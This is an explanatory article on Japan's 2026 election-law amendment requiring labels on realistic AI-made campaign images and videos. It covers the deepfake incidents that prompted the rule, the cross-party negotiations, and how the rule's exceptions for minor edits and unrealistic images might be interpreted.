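# Japan's 2026 cross-party agreement to label AI-made election images and videos

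## The agreement and the election law it changes

On 27 May 2026, Japan's ruling and opposition parties agreed to require labels on AI-made election images and videos that viewers might mistake for real photographs or footage. Content plainly made by AI needs no label, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections*. Parliament turned the agreement into law on 13 July 2026, and the final text also exempts slight AI edits, according to the internal affairs ministry's *Summary of the Amending Act*. The rule takes effect on 1 March 2027, with no penalty for violations.

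Generative AI is software that produces new images, sound or text on request. It can now turn one photograph of a candidate into a video of the candidate turning, gesturing and talking. It can also copy a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech and make it read any script. Used together, these abilities can produce footage of a speech the candidate never gave. Politicians are easy to imitate because their portraits are on posters and hours of their speeches are online. The same tools also have harmless uses, such as tidying the background of a portrait or animating a mascot, and a rule for elections has to deal with both the harmful and the harmless uses.

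The new rule is an article in the Public Offices Election Act, the 1950 statute that governs who may campaign, when and by what means. The Act bans campaigns from distributing leaflets, posters and similar material except in the forms it lists. This older structure explains much of what may look odd about the labelling rule to readers from countries with looser election laws.

### The campaign period

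Campaigning is legal only from the official notice of an election until the day before the vote. The city of Kariya's *On Election Campaigning* lists this period as 12 days for the House of Representatives (the lower house of parliament), 17 days for the House of Councillors (the upper house) or a prefectural governor, and nine days for a prefectural assembly. Candidates for mayor or for the assembly in an ordinary city like Kariya get one week.

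Fukui Prefecture's *Election Campaigning* explains that without such limits, money and influence would distort elections, and voters might end up with people who do not represent them. Anyone who campaigns before the period opens commits an offence. Before then, politicians may still seek a party's endorsement, negotiate the rent of a campaign office, have posters printed, publicise their policies, report to residents on the work of the assembly and send New Year greetings. These activities become early campaigning if they serve as cover for a request for votes. Kariya's officials tell candidates that whether an activity counts as early campaigning depends on its timing, method and other circumstances taken together.

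Polling day falls outside the campaign period, so when campaigning moved online, leaving a web page up could have counted as campaigning on the day of the vote. Legislators made an exception that lets pages posted during the campaign period stay up on polling day, as long as nobody adds to them or updates them.

### The 2013 internet reform

That exception comes from a reform that took effect on 26 May 2013 and applied from the next national election. Until then, the Act treated web pages as unlisted leaflets, so candidates and parties had to stop updating their websites, blogs and social media accounts when the campaign period began. A cross-party council explained the change in guidelines that Yokohama's election commission reproduced in its *Outline of the Lifting of the Ban on Internet Election Campaigning* (2013).

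It allowed anyone not already barred from campaigning, including ordinary voters, to campaign on websites, blogs, message boards, social media and video services. The parties reasoned that the internet carries a lot of information quickly and at little cost, and that voters should be able to argue with candidates and one another. The Act still barred minors, people who had lost their political rights through election offences, election officials, judges, prosecutors and police officers. Foreign nationals, whom the Act had never barred, could also campaign online.

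Email was the exception, as only candidates and parties could send campaign email, and only to people who had given the sender their address themselves. Recipients also had to have agreed to receive such email or, if they already subscribed to the sender's newsletter, not have refused it. Ordinary voters could not forward a candidate's message. The parties gave three reasons for these limits. First, the public cannot see email, which makes slander and impersonation easier. Second, the rules about recipients were so complicated that ordinary voters would have risked breaking them, and the penalty was up to two years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen, as well as the loss of political rights. Third, hostile email, such as messages carrying viruses, could burden the people who received it.

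The second reason is a little circular, since the parties had written the intricate rules themselves. Those rules defined email as messages sent by the standard mail protocol or to a telephone number. A private message on Facebook or on LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan, counted as a website. A voter could therefore send friends an appeal for a candidate through LINE, but could not legally email it to them. Separate rules still applied to paper, so anyone could post a candidate's flyer online, but it was illegal to print the flyer from there and hand it out.

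The 2026 law abolishes the special treatment of email and, according to the internal affairs ministry's *Outline of the Amending Act*, applies the rules for websites to it. From March 2027, ordinary voters may therefore send more by email, but a new provision will apply to them when they send realistic AI images.

### Campaign material, anti-candidate material and ordinary political speech

The labelling duty covers two kinds of material, and both definitions are older than the duty.

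Japanese courts treat conduct as campaigning if it aims to get a particular candidate elected in a particular election and is directly or indirectly necessary and advantageous for winning votes. Where people vote for party lists, the aim may be to elect a party's candidates. Campaign material is text, images or video used for campaigning. This includes what appears on a computer or phone screen, according to the *Handbook on the Special Provisions for Candidates for Public Office* (2025), a guide for internet companies by an industry council on the platform law.

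Anti-candidate material is meant only to stop someone from being elected. The cross-party guidelines trace the distinction between this and campaigning to case law, including a 1930 judgment by what was then Japan's highest court. Under that case law, an attack on one candidate is campaigning if its purpose is to help another, but not if the attacker has no one to promote. General comment on politics is neither campaigning nor anti-candidate material.

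If Sato and Tanaka are running for mayor, "Vote for Tanaka" is campaigning, and so is "Sato has wrecked the city's finances, so vote for Tanaka." A video that only urges people not to vote for Sato is anti-candidate material. An article arguing that the city borrows too much is ordinarily comment, even if it appears in the week of the election.

The guidelines include an example to show when a campaign may pay a contractor for online work. A contractor who posts that a rumour about a candidate is baseless is not campaigning. If the contractor adds that the candidate is working every day to pass a popular bill and deserves support, that is campaigning, and paying for it is probably bribery.

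The distinction is less clear in a two-person race, because whatever hurts one candidate usually helps the other. The test is the publisher's aim, which outsiders can only infer. The distinction still matters because the ban on early campaigning does not cover anti-candidate activity. A video that attacks Sato and promotes nobody is therefore lawful (defamation aside) a month before the official notice, and also on polling day. The 2013 reform required anyone distributing such material online between the official notice and the end of polling day to show contact details.

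### The duty to show contact details

Anyone who distributes campaign material through a website or social media must make sure that an email address, or another means of reaching them online, is correctly displayed on the recipient's screen. The same rule applies to anti-candidate material during the days just mentioned. The parties wanted publishers to take responsibility for what they put out, and anyone under attack to know where to reply. They expected this to deter slander and impersonation "to a certain extent".

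The requirement to show contact details is easy to meet. A website counts as a single document, so an address on the front page is normally enough. On a message board, each post is a separate document and needs its own details. A nickname is sufficient only if it links to a page that gives an address. Twitter and Facebook users don't need to add anything, because the service shows a username beside every post and other people can use it to contact the author. For an automated account, the person who made the bot is responsible for complying.

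The drafters modelled the AI labelling duty on the existing duty to display contact details on anti-candidate material. According to the internal affairs ministry's *Comparative Table of Old and New Provisions*, the contact-details duty moves from Article 142-5 to Article 142-4, and the labelling duty becomes the new Article 142-5. The new article uses the same formula, requiring the person who distributes the material to ensure that a statement about the use of AI is "correctly displayed" on the recipient's screen.

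The wording of the AI labelling duty is based on the duty to display contact details, which most people have met since 2013 without noticing. Contact details identify the publisher, so one username can cover many posts. An AI label applies to a particular image, and a social network cannot add it automatically unless it can tell how the user made the image. Users will therefore have to remember to label their images.

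The contact-details duty for websites and the labelling duty also differ in what happens when someone ignores them. Neither carries a fine or a prison term, but leaving out contact details has a consequence under a different statute.

### The platform law, the ministry and the April elections

That statute is the Information Distribution Platform Act, or platform law. It began in 2001 as a law on the liability of internet providers and took its present name after a 2024 amendment. It limits the damages that providers owe, whether they leave a harmful post up or take it down. It also gives people harmed by a post the right to learn who wrote it, and sets court procedures for such requests. Large platform operators, the companies behind the biggest social media and video services, have extra duties. They must deal quickly with requests to remove posts that violate someone's rights, tell users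 when and why they have taken a post down, and publish a yearly report on what they did.

This law has had special rules for elections since 2013. Ordinarily, a provider that receives a complaint can ask the author whether they agree to removal. If the author does not object within seven days, the provider can delete the post without owing the author damages. The wait is two days when a candidate or party complains of defamation in campaign or anti-candidate material from the campaign period. If the author has not displayed contact details, the provider may delete such material immediately without asking, but this provision does not require it to.

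The 2026 law updates the cross-references in this provision to match the new article numbers but does not change its scope. A defamatory post that lacks an email address can still be removed immediately, but the provision does not extend this to posts that lack an AI label. The law also gives large platform operators a broader duty to reduce the harm that false or illegal information does to fair elections.

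The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (hereafter the internal affairs ministry) is responsible for both statutes. It oversees elections as well as telecommunications, as Hürriyet Daily News mentioned in *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026). Its minister designates the large platform operators and will write the guidelines on their new duty. In the Diet, Japan's parliament, the House of Representatives passed the amendments in June and the House of Councillors passed them on 13 July, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation*.

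The first big test will be the unified local elections, in which much of Japan chooses governors, mayors and local assemblies every four years. Under a law enacted on 11 November 2026, prefectures and the largest cities will vote on 11 April 2027 and other municipalities on 25 April, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Special Law on Unified Local Election Dates Enacted* (2026). The internal affairs ministry expects about 1,000 contests, according to Akinai's *Unified Local Elections on 11 and 25 April 2027* (2026), and the official notice for the governors' races is due on 25 March. The amended election law applies to every election whose official notice falls on or after 1 March, so the duty takes effect a little over three weeks before the campaigns for governor begin.

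## Why the parties acted and how the agreement became law

The labelling rule came from the parties' second attempt to regulate social media in elections. The first followed the November 2024 election for governor of Hyogo, a prefecture in western Japan, where false information spread so widely that ruling and opposition parties opened talks on stricter rules. In February 2025 the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which leads the government, proposed a revision to clarify social media companies' responsibilities. The Diet then shelved the subject because of concerns about freedom of expression and political activity, according to Nation Thailand's *2025 POLLS* (2025). Some parties depended heavily on social media to reach voters, and opinions differed on how strict new rules should be.

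The July 2025 election for the House of Councillors therefore took place under the old law. The Public Offices Election Act already made it an offence to publish false information in order to stop a candidate from winning, and the Penal Code's provisions on defamation and insult can cover malicious posts. The internal affairs minister at the time, Seiichiro Murakami, asked social media companies to act against false information. The Democratic Party for the People, then in opposition, used AI to find false posts and published corrections on its website, and Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner, introduced AI-based fact-checking. But an LDP official called monitoring every platform "an overwhelming task".

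### Edited footage and an imitated voice

Two incidents from that campaign show the problem the parties faced. In the first, a post with a video claimed that Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister and leader of the LDP, had threatened a newscaster during a commercial break in a Nippon Television programme on 1 July, warning the newscaster not to mess with him. The Japan Fact-Check Center, a nonprofit organisation that checks online information, judged the post false, and the video was based on edited footage. Ordinary editing software can produce such a clip, and the labelling duty would apply to it only if the editor had used AI.

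The second involved a member of the House of Councillors who was seeking re-election for the Constitutional Democratic Party, then the main opposition party. The candidate complained on social media that a YouTube video used an AI-generated voice similar to the candidate's own to say things the candidate had never said. This is the candidate's account, and Nation Thailand reported no fact-checker's verdict on it and no audience figures for either video. The new rule does not clearly apply to this case because it covers images and videos but does not mention sound.

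### The smear video allegations

The next set of incidents was not reported until late April 2026, while the parties were negotiating, when the weekly magazine *Shukan Bunshun* began publishing reports about Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's camp. The magazine alleged that her publicly funded first secretary and others had made videos attacking her opponents and posted them through anonymous accounts. One target was Shinjiro Koizumi, now defence minister, whom Takaichi beat for the LDP leadership in 2025 before becoming prime minister. The videos called him "incapable" and a "puppet of hereditary politics", according to The Star's *Japan PM Takaichi denies online smear campaign against opponents by her camp* (2026). The magazine made similar allegations about the general election of February 2026.

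Its reports cited emails and audio recordings and alleged that the campaign had used AI to mass-produce the videos, according to Xinhua's *Japanese PM Takaichi submits statement over smear video scandal* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, and Beijing was in open dispute with Takaichi over Taiwan, so its coverage warrants some caution. But Hürriyet Daily News also described the allegations as involving AI-generated content.

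Takaichi has denied the allegations throughout, although her account of the contacts behind them has changed. On 8 May she told a parliamentary meeting that, according to her staff, they had not shared negative information or videos about other candidates (Jiji Press, *Japan PM Takaichi Denies Sharing Defamatory Videos on Rivals*). At a press conference that month she said that neither she nor any of her secretaries had met the man. When a reporter from the Asahi Shimbun newspaper asked whether there might have been contact online, she replied that she did not know, according to a provisional translation by the Prime Minister's Office, but insisted that her office had never made or spread slanderous videos about other candidates.

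By early June, recordings had come out that allegedly captured an online meeting between Prime Minister Takaichi's secretary and the man who made the videos. The opposition Centrist Reform Alliance and others wanted to summon the secretary to the Diet, according to Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi Faces Challenges from Defamatory Video Scandal*. By mid-June, Takaichi had been forced to correct her earlier answers in parliament, J-CAST News reported.

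The secretary, Tsuyoshi Kinoshita, responded in a written statement on 22 July. He admitted meeting the man online but said he did not clearly remember him, and thought they had probably discussed the man's experience with social media and the state of the leadership race. He denied asking for defamatory videos and said he could not confirm that the published recording came from that meeting, according to Adnkronos' *PM Takaichi's Secretary Denies Creating Defamatory Videos* (2026). He also said he had found no record of the emails he allegedly sent during the general election campaign and did not recall any. Akira Nagatsuma, a Centrist Reform Alliance lawmaker, again demanded that he testify in person.

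Takaichi's side has acknowledged that the meeting took place but still denies commissioning the videos. The statement came nine days after the law passed, so legislators voted without knowing what the secretary would say. The labelling duty would not have applied to the leadership race in any case, because the Public Offices Election Act does not cover a party's internal contests. In a general election, the duty would apply to realistic AI videos of this kind, but the label would show only that AI was used, not who ordered the video.

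### AI fakes in the February 2026 election

Takaichi dissolved the House of Representatives on 23 January 2026, and voters cast their ballots 16 days later, the shortest such interval since the Second World War. The Centrist Reform Alliance was at most a few weeks old. Lower house members of the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito had formed it in response to reports of an early election. Komeito had by then left its coalition with the LDP.

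Someone used AI to alter a campaign broadcast by the new party's co-leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, so that the two men appeared to dance together, and the altered video drew more than 1.6 million views on X, according to The Star's *Japan election*. The Japan Fact-Check Center included the video in its survey of AI fakes from the campaign. The view count doesn't measure how many people believed the dance was real and how many were simply amused by it. That uncertainty also makes it unclear whether the new law would require a label on the video.

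The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation* describes other fakes that were more obviously political, including a video of two party leaders beside a red, communist-style logo and a YouTube channel with nearly six million views that showed AI-generated grandmothers complaining about politics. The fact-checkers also found flattering fakes that could help a candidate, such as videos of elderly people cheering wildly for Takaichi.

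The best available count comes from *The AI Flood Is Eroding Democracy*, an article by the Japan Fact-Check Center's editor, Daisuke Furuta (2026), in the election-education magazine *Voters*. During the campaign, his centre and Japanese newspapers and broadcasters published 96 articles checking false or misleading information. Sixteen of them dealt with content that the checkers suspected was AI-made, compared with one such article in the House of Councillors election seven months earlier.

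That is a steep rise, but it is a count of articles, so it depends partly on what editors chose to investigate. Furuta thinks the technology had changed. Viewers used to be able to spot a fake by a blurred jaw or an odd mouth movement, but in 2026 many fakes had convincing light, blinking and intonation, and people without technical knowledge could make them in large numbers. He also blames short videos, which leave out context, take longer to check than text, and reach viewers through recommendation systems that show them more of whatever they have just watched.

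GMO Brand Security, which protects brands against impersonation, and the AI firm NABLAS collected a much larger data set of 3,518,661 election-related posts, images and videos from X, TikTok and Facebook between 27 January and 7 February. GMO's *Social Media Survey of the February 2026 House of Representatives Election* (2026) reported no marked increase in AI fakes during the campaign, which seems at first to contradict him. But the share of images and videos marked as AI-made rose, peaking at 1.46 times its level on the day of the official notice, and posts with AI-made images or videos tended to spread more easily on X and Facebook.

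Furuta compared one election with another, while GMO Brand Security compared days within a single campaign, so both findings would be right if AI fakes were already common when the campaign opened. The company's scan also left out YouTube, where the AI grandmothers had their channel. The company concluded that third parties cannot reliably recognise AI fakes with current technology and that a visible watermark is the most dependable clue. A scan that depends on watermarks will miss fakes by people who remove them, the group legislators were most worried about.

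### Did the fakes change votes?

Nobody has shown that AI fakes changed the result in February, and the available figures point to other explanations. The Centrist Reform Alliance, the target of the dancing video, fell from 167 seats to 49. It won 18.23 per cent of the party-list vote, nearly 14 points below its two parent parties' combined share at the previous general election. Masamitsu Takahashi, a political commentator at Jiji Press, attributed this mainly to liberal supporters of the Constitutional Democratic Party, who deserted the alliance after it accepted the country's security laws as constitutional and agreed to conditional restarts of nuclear plants. He attributed the LDP's landslide mostly to Takaichi's personal popularity, and partly to opposition candidates splitting the vote in single-seat districts.

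Polls taken during the campaign fit that reading. The political scientist Masao Matsumoto published results from three rounds of a phone-based survey with 260,000 to 270,000 respondents. In the single-seat districts, 12 per cent of those asked at the end of January intended to vote for the alliance, and 14 per cent did so in the last days before the election. Over the same period the LDP rose from 23 to 31 per cent. Some of these gains must have come from late deciders. The alliance might have gained more without the fakes, but its support was low from the start and did not collapse while they were circulating.

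There were also reports of organised foreign interference, including a campaign against Takaichi by Chinese-linked accounts. Furuta reasoned that such operations could not have decided the election, because her party won so heavily, but he still considers the attempt serious.

Research on belief is more worrying than research on votes, although surprisingly little of it deals with AI. Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University surveyed 1,793 voters online between election night and 10 February about five claims that had been confirmed as false. About half had come across at least one. Those who had encountered a claim believed it about 80 per cent of the time, according to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026). The most familiar claim was that foreign speculators were behind the rise in the price of flats. 44 per cent of respondents had come across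 it, and nine in ten of those believed it, according to the full results reproduced in *Voters*.

None of the five claims was an AI fake. Two concerned economic policy, one attributed an invented remark to Saito, and another presented a real photograph of a Takaichi rally as New Year's Eve crowds in Tokyo. The fifth wrongly described real footage of the crowd at a Centrist Reform Alliance speech as AI-generated. About 12 per cent of respondents had encountered that claim, and two thirds of them believed it. A party can evidently lose credibility when people mistake its real footage for AI, and a duty to label fakes does not directly help it.

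Television was the most common source of the false claims, named by 33 per cent of respondents, followed by news websites and apps at 23 per cent and social media at 20 per cent. Ogasawara suggested that television news may have helped to spread falsehoods and called for more careful reporting of fact-checks. He also thought that fake AI videos had made it hard for individuals to check facts. His survey is good evidence that Japanese voters believe a lot of false information at election time, but it is much weaker evidence for a rule about AI images. In making their case, the parties relied more on the incidents and on what they expected to happen next.

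They expected the unified local elections to come next. Furuta warned that fact-checkers would not keep up, because the campaigns are shorter than in national elections and run all over the country at once. He wanted the law to require detection and disclosure of deepfakes. He also wanted recommendation systems to be regulated and teaching in schools to improve.

### The governors' request

Prefectural governors had also been asking for regulation. In October 2025, the National Governors' Association set up a study group on local government and democracy, which examined the whole election system, including online campaigning, and reported in April 2026. The association then asked the national government and others for new rules on the use of social media and for mechanisms to stop false information from spreading, according to its *On the Enactment of the Act Amending the Public Offices Election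 Act* (2026).

The governors had an obvious stake because a governor's race in Hyogo had started the parties' talks, and the first elections under any new law would include races for governor. Their request also gave the demand a basis other than one party's grievances.

But by then nearly every side had a grievance. An LDP prime minister had been the subject of a fake threat, an opposition candidate had complained of a cloned voice, and fake videos had shown the alliance's leaders dancing. Takaichi's opponents suspected her campaign of producing smears, and hostile accounts had targeted her. A rule that applied equally to everyone was easier to agree on in 2026 than when only some parties had suffered. This is an inference from the order of events, as the parties have not ranked their reasons.

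The Takaichi allegations probably added urgency, but they did not start the process. On 27 April, at about the time the first magazine report appeared, ruling and opposition lawmakers agreed to work towards drafting rules on fake news and defamation in elections (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japanese lawmakers push legal changes for social media election rules*). They were already considering AI-related risks and the responsibilities of social media companies.

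### From the platforms' duty to the users' duty

The negotiations took place in a cross-party council on election campaigns, where nine parties reached the first substantial agreement on 14 May. Jiji Press' *Japan to Oblige Social Media Operators to Combat Fake Info* named two of them, the LDP and the Centrist Reform Alliance. LDP lawmaker Ichiro Aisawa spoke at the meeting, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to oblige social media operators to combat fake info* (2026). He later defended the bill in the Diet's debate over free speech.

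The May agreement was mostly about companies. Platforms would have to reduce the harm that false information and slander do in elections, for instance by stopping payments to users for popular posts and improving how they handle deletion requests. They would also have to assess their own efforts, publish the results, and label AI-generated content on their services. The parties asked the Legislative Bureau of the House of Representatives, which drafts bills for members, to start work on one. They expected the bill to relax the rules on campaign email as well.

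On 27 May, the parties narrowed the labelling plan from AI-generated content in general to realistic campaign images and videos. They also agreed that the Public Offices Election Act should prohibit internet users from harming the fairness of elections by spreading falsehoods about candidates, but had not decided whether offenders would face penalties. They were also considering measures against people who disrupt campaigning by shouting, Jiji Press reported.

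By June the prohibition had become milder. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Responsibility of Social Media Users during Elections* (2026) reported that a rough outline of the legislation gave users a responsibility not to spread false information during campaigns. The final law keeps this milder wording. In its Japanese summary, the internal affairs ministry calls the labelling rule a *gimu*, an obligation, and the rule against falsehoods a *sekimu*, a weaker word closer to "responsibility". English reports have struggled to translate *sekimu*. Within two days in June, Jiji's translators rendered it first as an obligation and then as something users "would be urged" to do.

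The bigger change moved the duty to label from a handful of large companies to anyone who posts campaign material. The plan of 14 May gave this duty to the platforms, but the bill that reached the Diet on 24 June required users to indicate that they had posted images or videos created or modified with AI, according to The Mainichi's *Japan* (2026). One practical reason may have been that platforms often cannot tell how a picture was made. GMO Brand Security found that many images and videos on social networks had lost the embedded data that might have shown their origin, and attributed this to the networks' processing of uploads. The person who makes an image knows how it was made, though people who share it may not.

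Platforms kept their general duty to reduce harm, but labelling AI content was no longer a specific obligation for them.

### The bill and the votes

Six parties sponsored the bills of 24 June, according to Jiji Press' *Ruling, Opposition Parties Submit Bills on Social Media Use*. The government-side sponsors were the LDP and its new coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party. The four opposition sponsors were the Centrist Reform Alliance, the Democratic Party for the People, Sanseito and Team Mirai.

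If all six sponsoring parties were among the nine parties of 14 May, three of the nine did not sponsor the bills. Those three may not have changed their minds. The sponsors introduced the bills in the House of Representatives, where former members of the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito had joined the alliance. The two parties still sat separately in the House of Councillors.

Opposition support mattered despite the LDP's landslide because the governing parties had no majority in the House of Councillors. The lack of a majority there had already delayed the national budget until April that year. The LDP held 316 of the 465 seats in the House of Representatives, which gave it the two-thirds majority needed to pass a bill again after the House of Councillors had rejected it. But the Diet session was due to end in July, and a bill that the main opposition parties had helped write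 was far more likely to pass in time for the local elections.

The lower house's Special Committee on Political Reform unanimously approved the bills on 25 June, the day after the parties submitted them, according to Jiji Press' *Lower House Panel OKs Bills on Social Media Use*. The committee attached a resolution asking the internal affairs minister to give examples of what platforms should do, including detecting AI-generated content. The resolution thus revived the platforms' original labelling task as a suggestion for ministerial guidelines.

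Aisawa told the public that the bill gave the utmost consideration to freedom of expression, a concern that had contributed to the failure of the 2025 effort. The newspaper Nikkei noted that the bill left measures against harmful information to the companies' discretion, according to a summary in Business and Human Rights Centre's *Japan* (2026). This discretion avoids having officials order the removal of particular political posts, but it also makes the outcome depend on how much the companies decide to do.

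On 26 June the full House of Representatives passed the bills "by a majority vote", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bills to Regulate Social Media in Elections*. The phrase suggests that some members voted against the bills, but Jiji did not identify them or give their reasons. The committee had been unanimous the day before, so the dissent presumably came from small parties without a seat on the committee, or from individual members.

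The lower house passed the bills in three days. The parties could move that quickly because they had already negotiated the terms in the council, where they narrowed the labelling duty and shifted it to users. The House of Councillors took a little over two weeks and passed the bills into law on 13 July.

The rules omit some of what the parties had discussed in May, including penalties for users. The parties had also discussed people who shout down speakers, but the law only calls for further study of how to deal with the obstruction of street speeches. According to the internal affairs ministry, the law also schedules a review of internet voting for Japanese citizens abroad about a year after its promulgation.

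On the day of enactment, the president of the National Governors' Association, Governor Shuichi Abe of Nagano, thanked legislators for acting on the substance of its request. The association asked the government to monitor how the law worked in practice and consider further measures on social media campaigning. It also asked for a lower minimum age for candidates, a return to common dates for local elections, and an end to the merged constituencies in which two prefectures share their seats in the House of Councillors. The next day, the internal affairs minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, called the new rules "extremely important" for the fairness of elections, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

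## Which images and videos need a label

As enacted, the labelling duty in Article 142-5 applies to any image or video made or altered with AI, with two exceptions. It does not cover alterations that are slight by ordinary social standards, or images and videos that carry no risk of being mistaken for real footage or photographs.

The enacted text requires a label on every AI image unless an exception applies, and the exception for unrealistic images applies only if there is no risk of confusion. This wording seems to imply that a doubtful image needs a label. The phrase "may be mistaken", which Jiji Press used for the May agreement, could suggest instead that someone must first show that a picture is deceptive.

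The exception for slight changes applies only to alterations of existing images or videos. Read literally, the article requires a label on a photo-like picture of a blue sky that a campaign generates with AI to put behind a slogan. The picture is harmless, but AI made all of it instead of altering an original.

### Images and videos, but not sound

The duty applies to an "image or video", so it does not cover text written by AI. *How Will Generative AI Change Elections?*, by Noriyuki Hayashi (2026), who teaches at Nihon University, gives examples of such text. They include AI summaries and translations of policies, and answers to voters' policy questions from an AI system published by the campaign of a candidate for local office.

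An audio clip on its own does not need a label either. Sound is neither an image nor a video, and the whole article concerns what the election law calls documents and pictures. According to the internal affairs ministry's comparative table, distributing such material over the internet means making it appear on the recipient's screen. A fake recording of a candidate accepting a bribe could therefore circulate as a sound file without a label. One of Noriyuki Hayashi's main examples of AI abuse used only audio. Before the 2024 presidential primary in New Hampshire, voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote.

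Real footage with a cloned voice is harder to classify. If AI also changes the speaker's lips to match the new words, the video needs a label because the picture has been altered. But a forger can leave the picture unaltered by using footage shot from behind the speaker or from the back of a hall. Whether that video needs a label depends on whether "video" includes the soundtrack, which is not defined in the text.

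The Japanese word in the article, *eizō*, usually refers to the moving picture, and it also forms part of the article's term for a device's screen. This wording better fits a narrow reading, under which unaltered footage with a fake soundtrack needs no label. But that reading leaves out one of the easiest ways to fake a speech. People watch picture and sound together, so a viewer of such a clip would wrongly believe that a camera had recorded the candidate saying those words, which is the mistake the rule is meant to prevent.

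The narrow reading would also exempt many harmless videos. Noriyuki Hayashi describes local assembly candidates who post clips of their speeches and assembly work with automatic subtitles, illustrations and a synthetic voice. On the narrow reading, the voice would not need a label. Neither would the illustrations, which are plainly drawings, or the subtitles, which change the footage only slightly, if at all.

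### What counts as AI

Article 142-5 takes its definition of AI from Article 2 of the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025. In Noriyuki Hayashi's paraphrase, Article 2 defines AI-related technology as technology that can replace or assist human cognition, inference and judgement. The paraphrase does not limit the definition to software that generates pictures.

The broad definition makes more sense in the AI Act, where it comes from. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Outline of the AI Act*, Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were uneasy about the technology. The Act mainly sets up a strategy headquarters and a national plan, and supports research and training. A broad definition does little harm there because it mainly expands what the government can promote. In the election law, however, the same definition helps determine whether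 a private person has broken a rule.

Taken literally, the agreement covers a lot of everyday software. Phones can recognise faces and remove noise from dark pictures, and editing programs can separate a person's hair from the background. Some phones apply AI correction as someone takes a picture, as Furuta (2026) notes in *Did the Flood of AI Sludge Sway the US Midterms?* A candidate's snapshot of a street festival might count as an image altered with AI.

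The parties probably did not want labels on ordinary phone photographs, and the exceptions could exclude them for two reasons. Most people would consider automatic correction a slight alteration. The photographs are also real, so it would be odd to say that viewers "mistake" them for real ones. Both arguments are inferences.

The definition is so broad that whether an image or video needs a label depends mostly on the exceptions. It leaves out fakes made without AI, such as a montage cut and pasted by hand, a scene built manually in 3D software or a film of an actor made up to look like the candidate. If a skilled editor made a false photograph by hand and an AI tool produced the same one, only the AI version would need a label. Users of editing programs that mix AI and older tools may not know which kind they have used.

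### Minor alterations

An alteration is minor if its content is slight by the ordinary standards of society (*shakai tsūnen*). This wording leaves room for case-by-case judgement and sets no limit on how much of a picture may change. The word "content" suggests that the meaning of a change matters more than its size. If that inference is right, a portrait doesn't need a label when a cluttered background is replaced with plain grey, because voters learn nothing new about the candidate even though most of the picture has changed. A group photograph does need one if a disgraced businessman has been removed, even from a small corner, because voters might care that he was there.

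Campaign portraits are a useful test because retouching them is already customary. For *"The Faces Are for Illustration"* (2026), Kansai TV visited a production company that has worked on more than 1,000 elections. Its staff lighten skin tones and remove moles, and use AI to remove reflections of fluorescent lights from candidates' glasses. The company limits AI to such corrections and adopted guidelines on its use in November 2026. Voters have long accepted this kind of retouching, so it is very probably minor.

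In a by-election on 15 November for the city assembly of Amagasaki, in Hyogo, election officials thought at least four of the 12 candidates might have used posters made with generative AI. A former prefectural assembly member campaigning for one of them told Kansai TV that the faces were AI-made and only illustrative. No rule requires a poster to show the candidate's own face, and the officials said they could not order anyone to remove a picture.

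The head of the production company said that generating a new face went far beyond correction. The wording of Article 142-5 supports that view. Once the new rule takes effect, a candidate who uploads a photo-like AI face as campaign material will need to label it. The rule will not apply to paper posters.

The text is unclear about portraits between these two extremes. Most people would probably regard using AI to smooth a few wrinkles as normal flattery. Making a candidate look 20 years younger is difficult to call slight, because it could mislead voters about whether the candidate is fit for four years in office. A retouched portrait begins to need a label somewhere between these two examples, and that point may move with social standards as people get used to AI retouching.

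Even a simple correction can change an image more than the user intended, as a dispute in the United States shows. On the night of the November 2026 midterm elections, Olivia Reingold of The Free Press posted a picture of a woman's shoes and handbag, which she said she had taken at a Democratic rally in Michigan. A fashion reporter noticed that the bag did not match any real Chanel model and that the shoes looked wrong. Another journalist ran the picture through detection tools and accused Reingold of using an AI-made image without saying so.

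Reingold replied that she had only asked ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen her photograph. Craig Silverman of the newsletter Indicator compared the two versions and found that ChatGPT had also distorted the picture. But he questioned whether "AI-generated" was an accurate label.

Furuta uses this case to ask whether the Japanese exception covers brightening by ChatGPT and the distortions that come with it. On 10 November, four months after the law passed, he still considered the question open. The text refers to what was altered, not what the user intended, so a person who only wanted more light could still end up with an image that needs a label. A slightly wrong handbag in a crowd is probably a minor alteration, but a change to a candidate's face or the words on a protester's placard probably is not.

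Detection software does not resolve this. One of the detectors used in the Reingold dispute, Google DeepMind's SynthID Detector, looks for an invisible watermark that participating companies' AI tools put into their images. It correctly found that an OpenAI tool had made or edited the picture. But as Furuta points out, the result would have been the same if ChatGPT had added a whole person. The exception depends on how much the AI tool changed the image, which the detector doesn't show.

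### The realism test

Under the realism test, an image or video is exempt as unrealistic if nobody could mistake it for something actually filmed or photographed. The internal affairs ministry's summary of the law gives illustrations and animation as examples. A cartoon of a candidate is therefore exempt, even if nobody can tell that AI drew it. An AI picture in the style of an oil painting should be exempt too.

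One Amagasaki resident told Kansai TV that the posters had looked clearly AI-made to them. In May, the parties had described plainly AI-made content as exempt, so this resident might have concluded that a face like the one on the posters needed no label online. Under the enacted text, one person recognizing the face as AI-made is not enough to exempt it if other voters could still take it for a photograph of the candidate.

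An AI video of a crowd that never gathered clearly needs a label in campaign material. The candidate need not appear in it, because the article does not require an image to show any particular person. A realistic AI picture of a smiling family on a candidate's website needs a label, and so does one of a derelict hospital in an attack on the mayor. J-CAST News described an AI-made fake of a Takaichi speech from the February 2026 election. The wording also clearly covers a realistic fake speech like that if someone uses it to win votes for a candidate or take votes away from one.

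On a literal reading, an AI-made screenshot of a false news page or an invented chart of poll results does not need a label, because people do not normally think of screenshots or charts as filmed or photographed. Both may still fool voters. If AI instead shows the same false news page on a phone in someone's hand, the image does need a label because it resembles a photograph. This distinction is an inference from the wording, and it has little to do with how much harm the fake could do.

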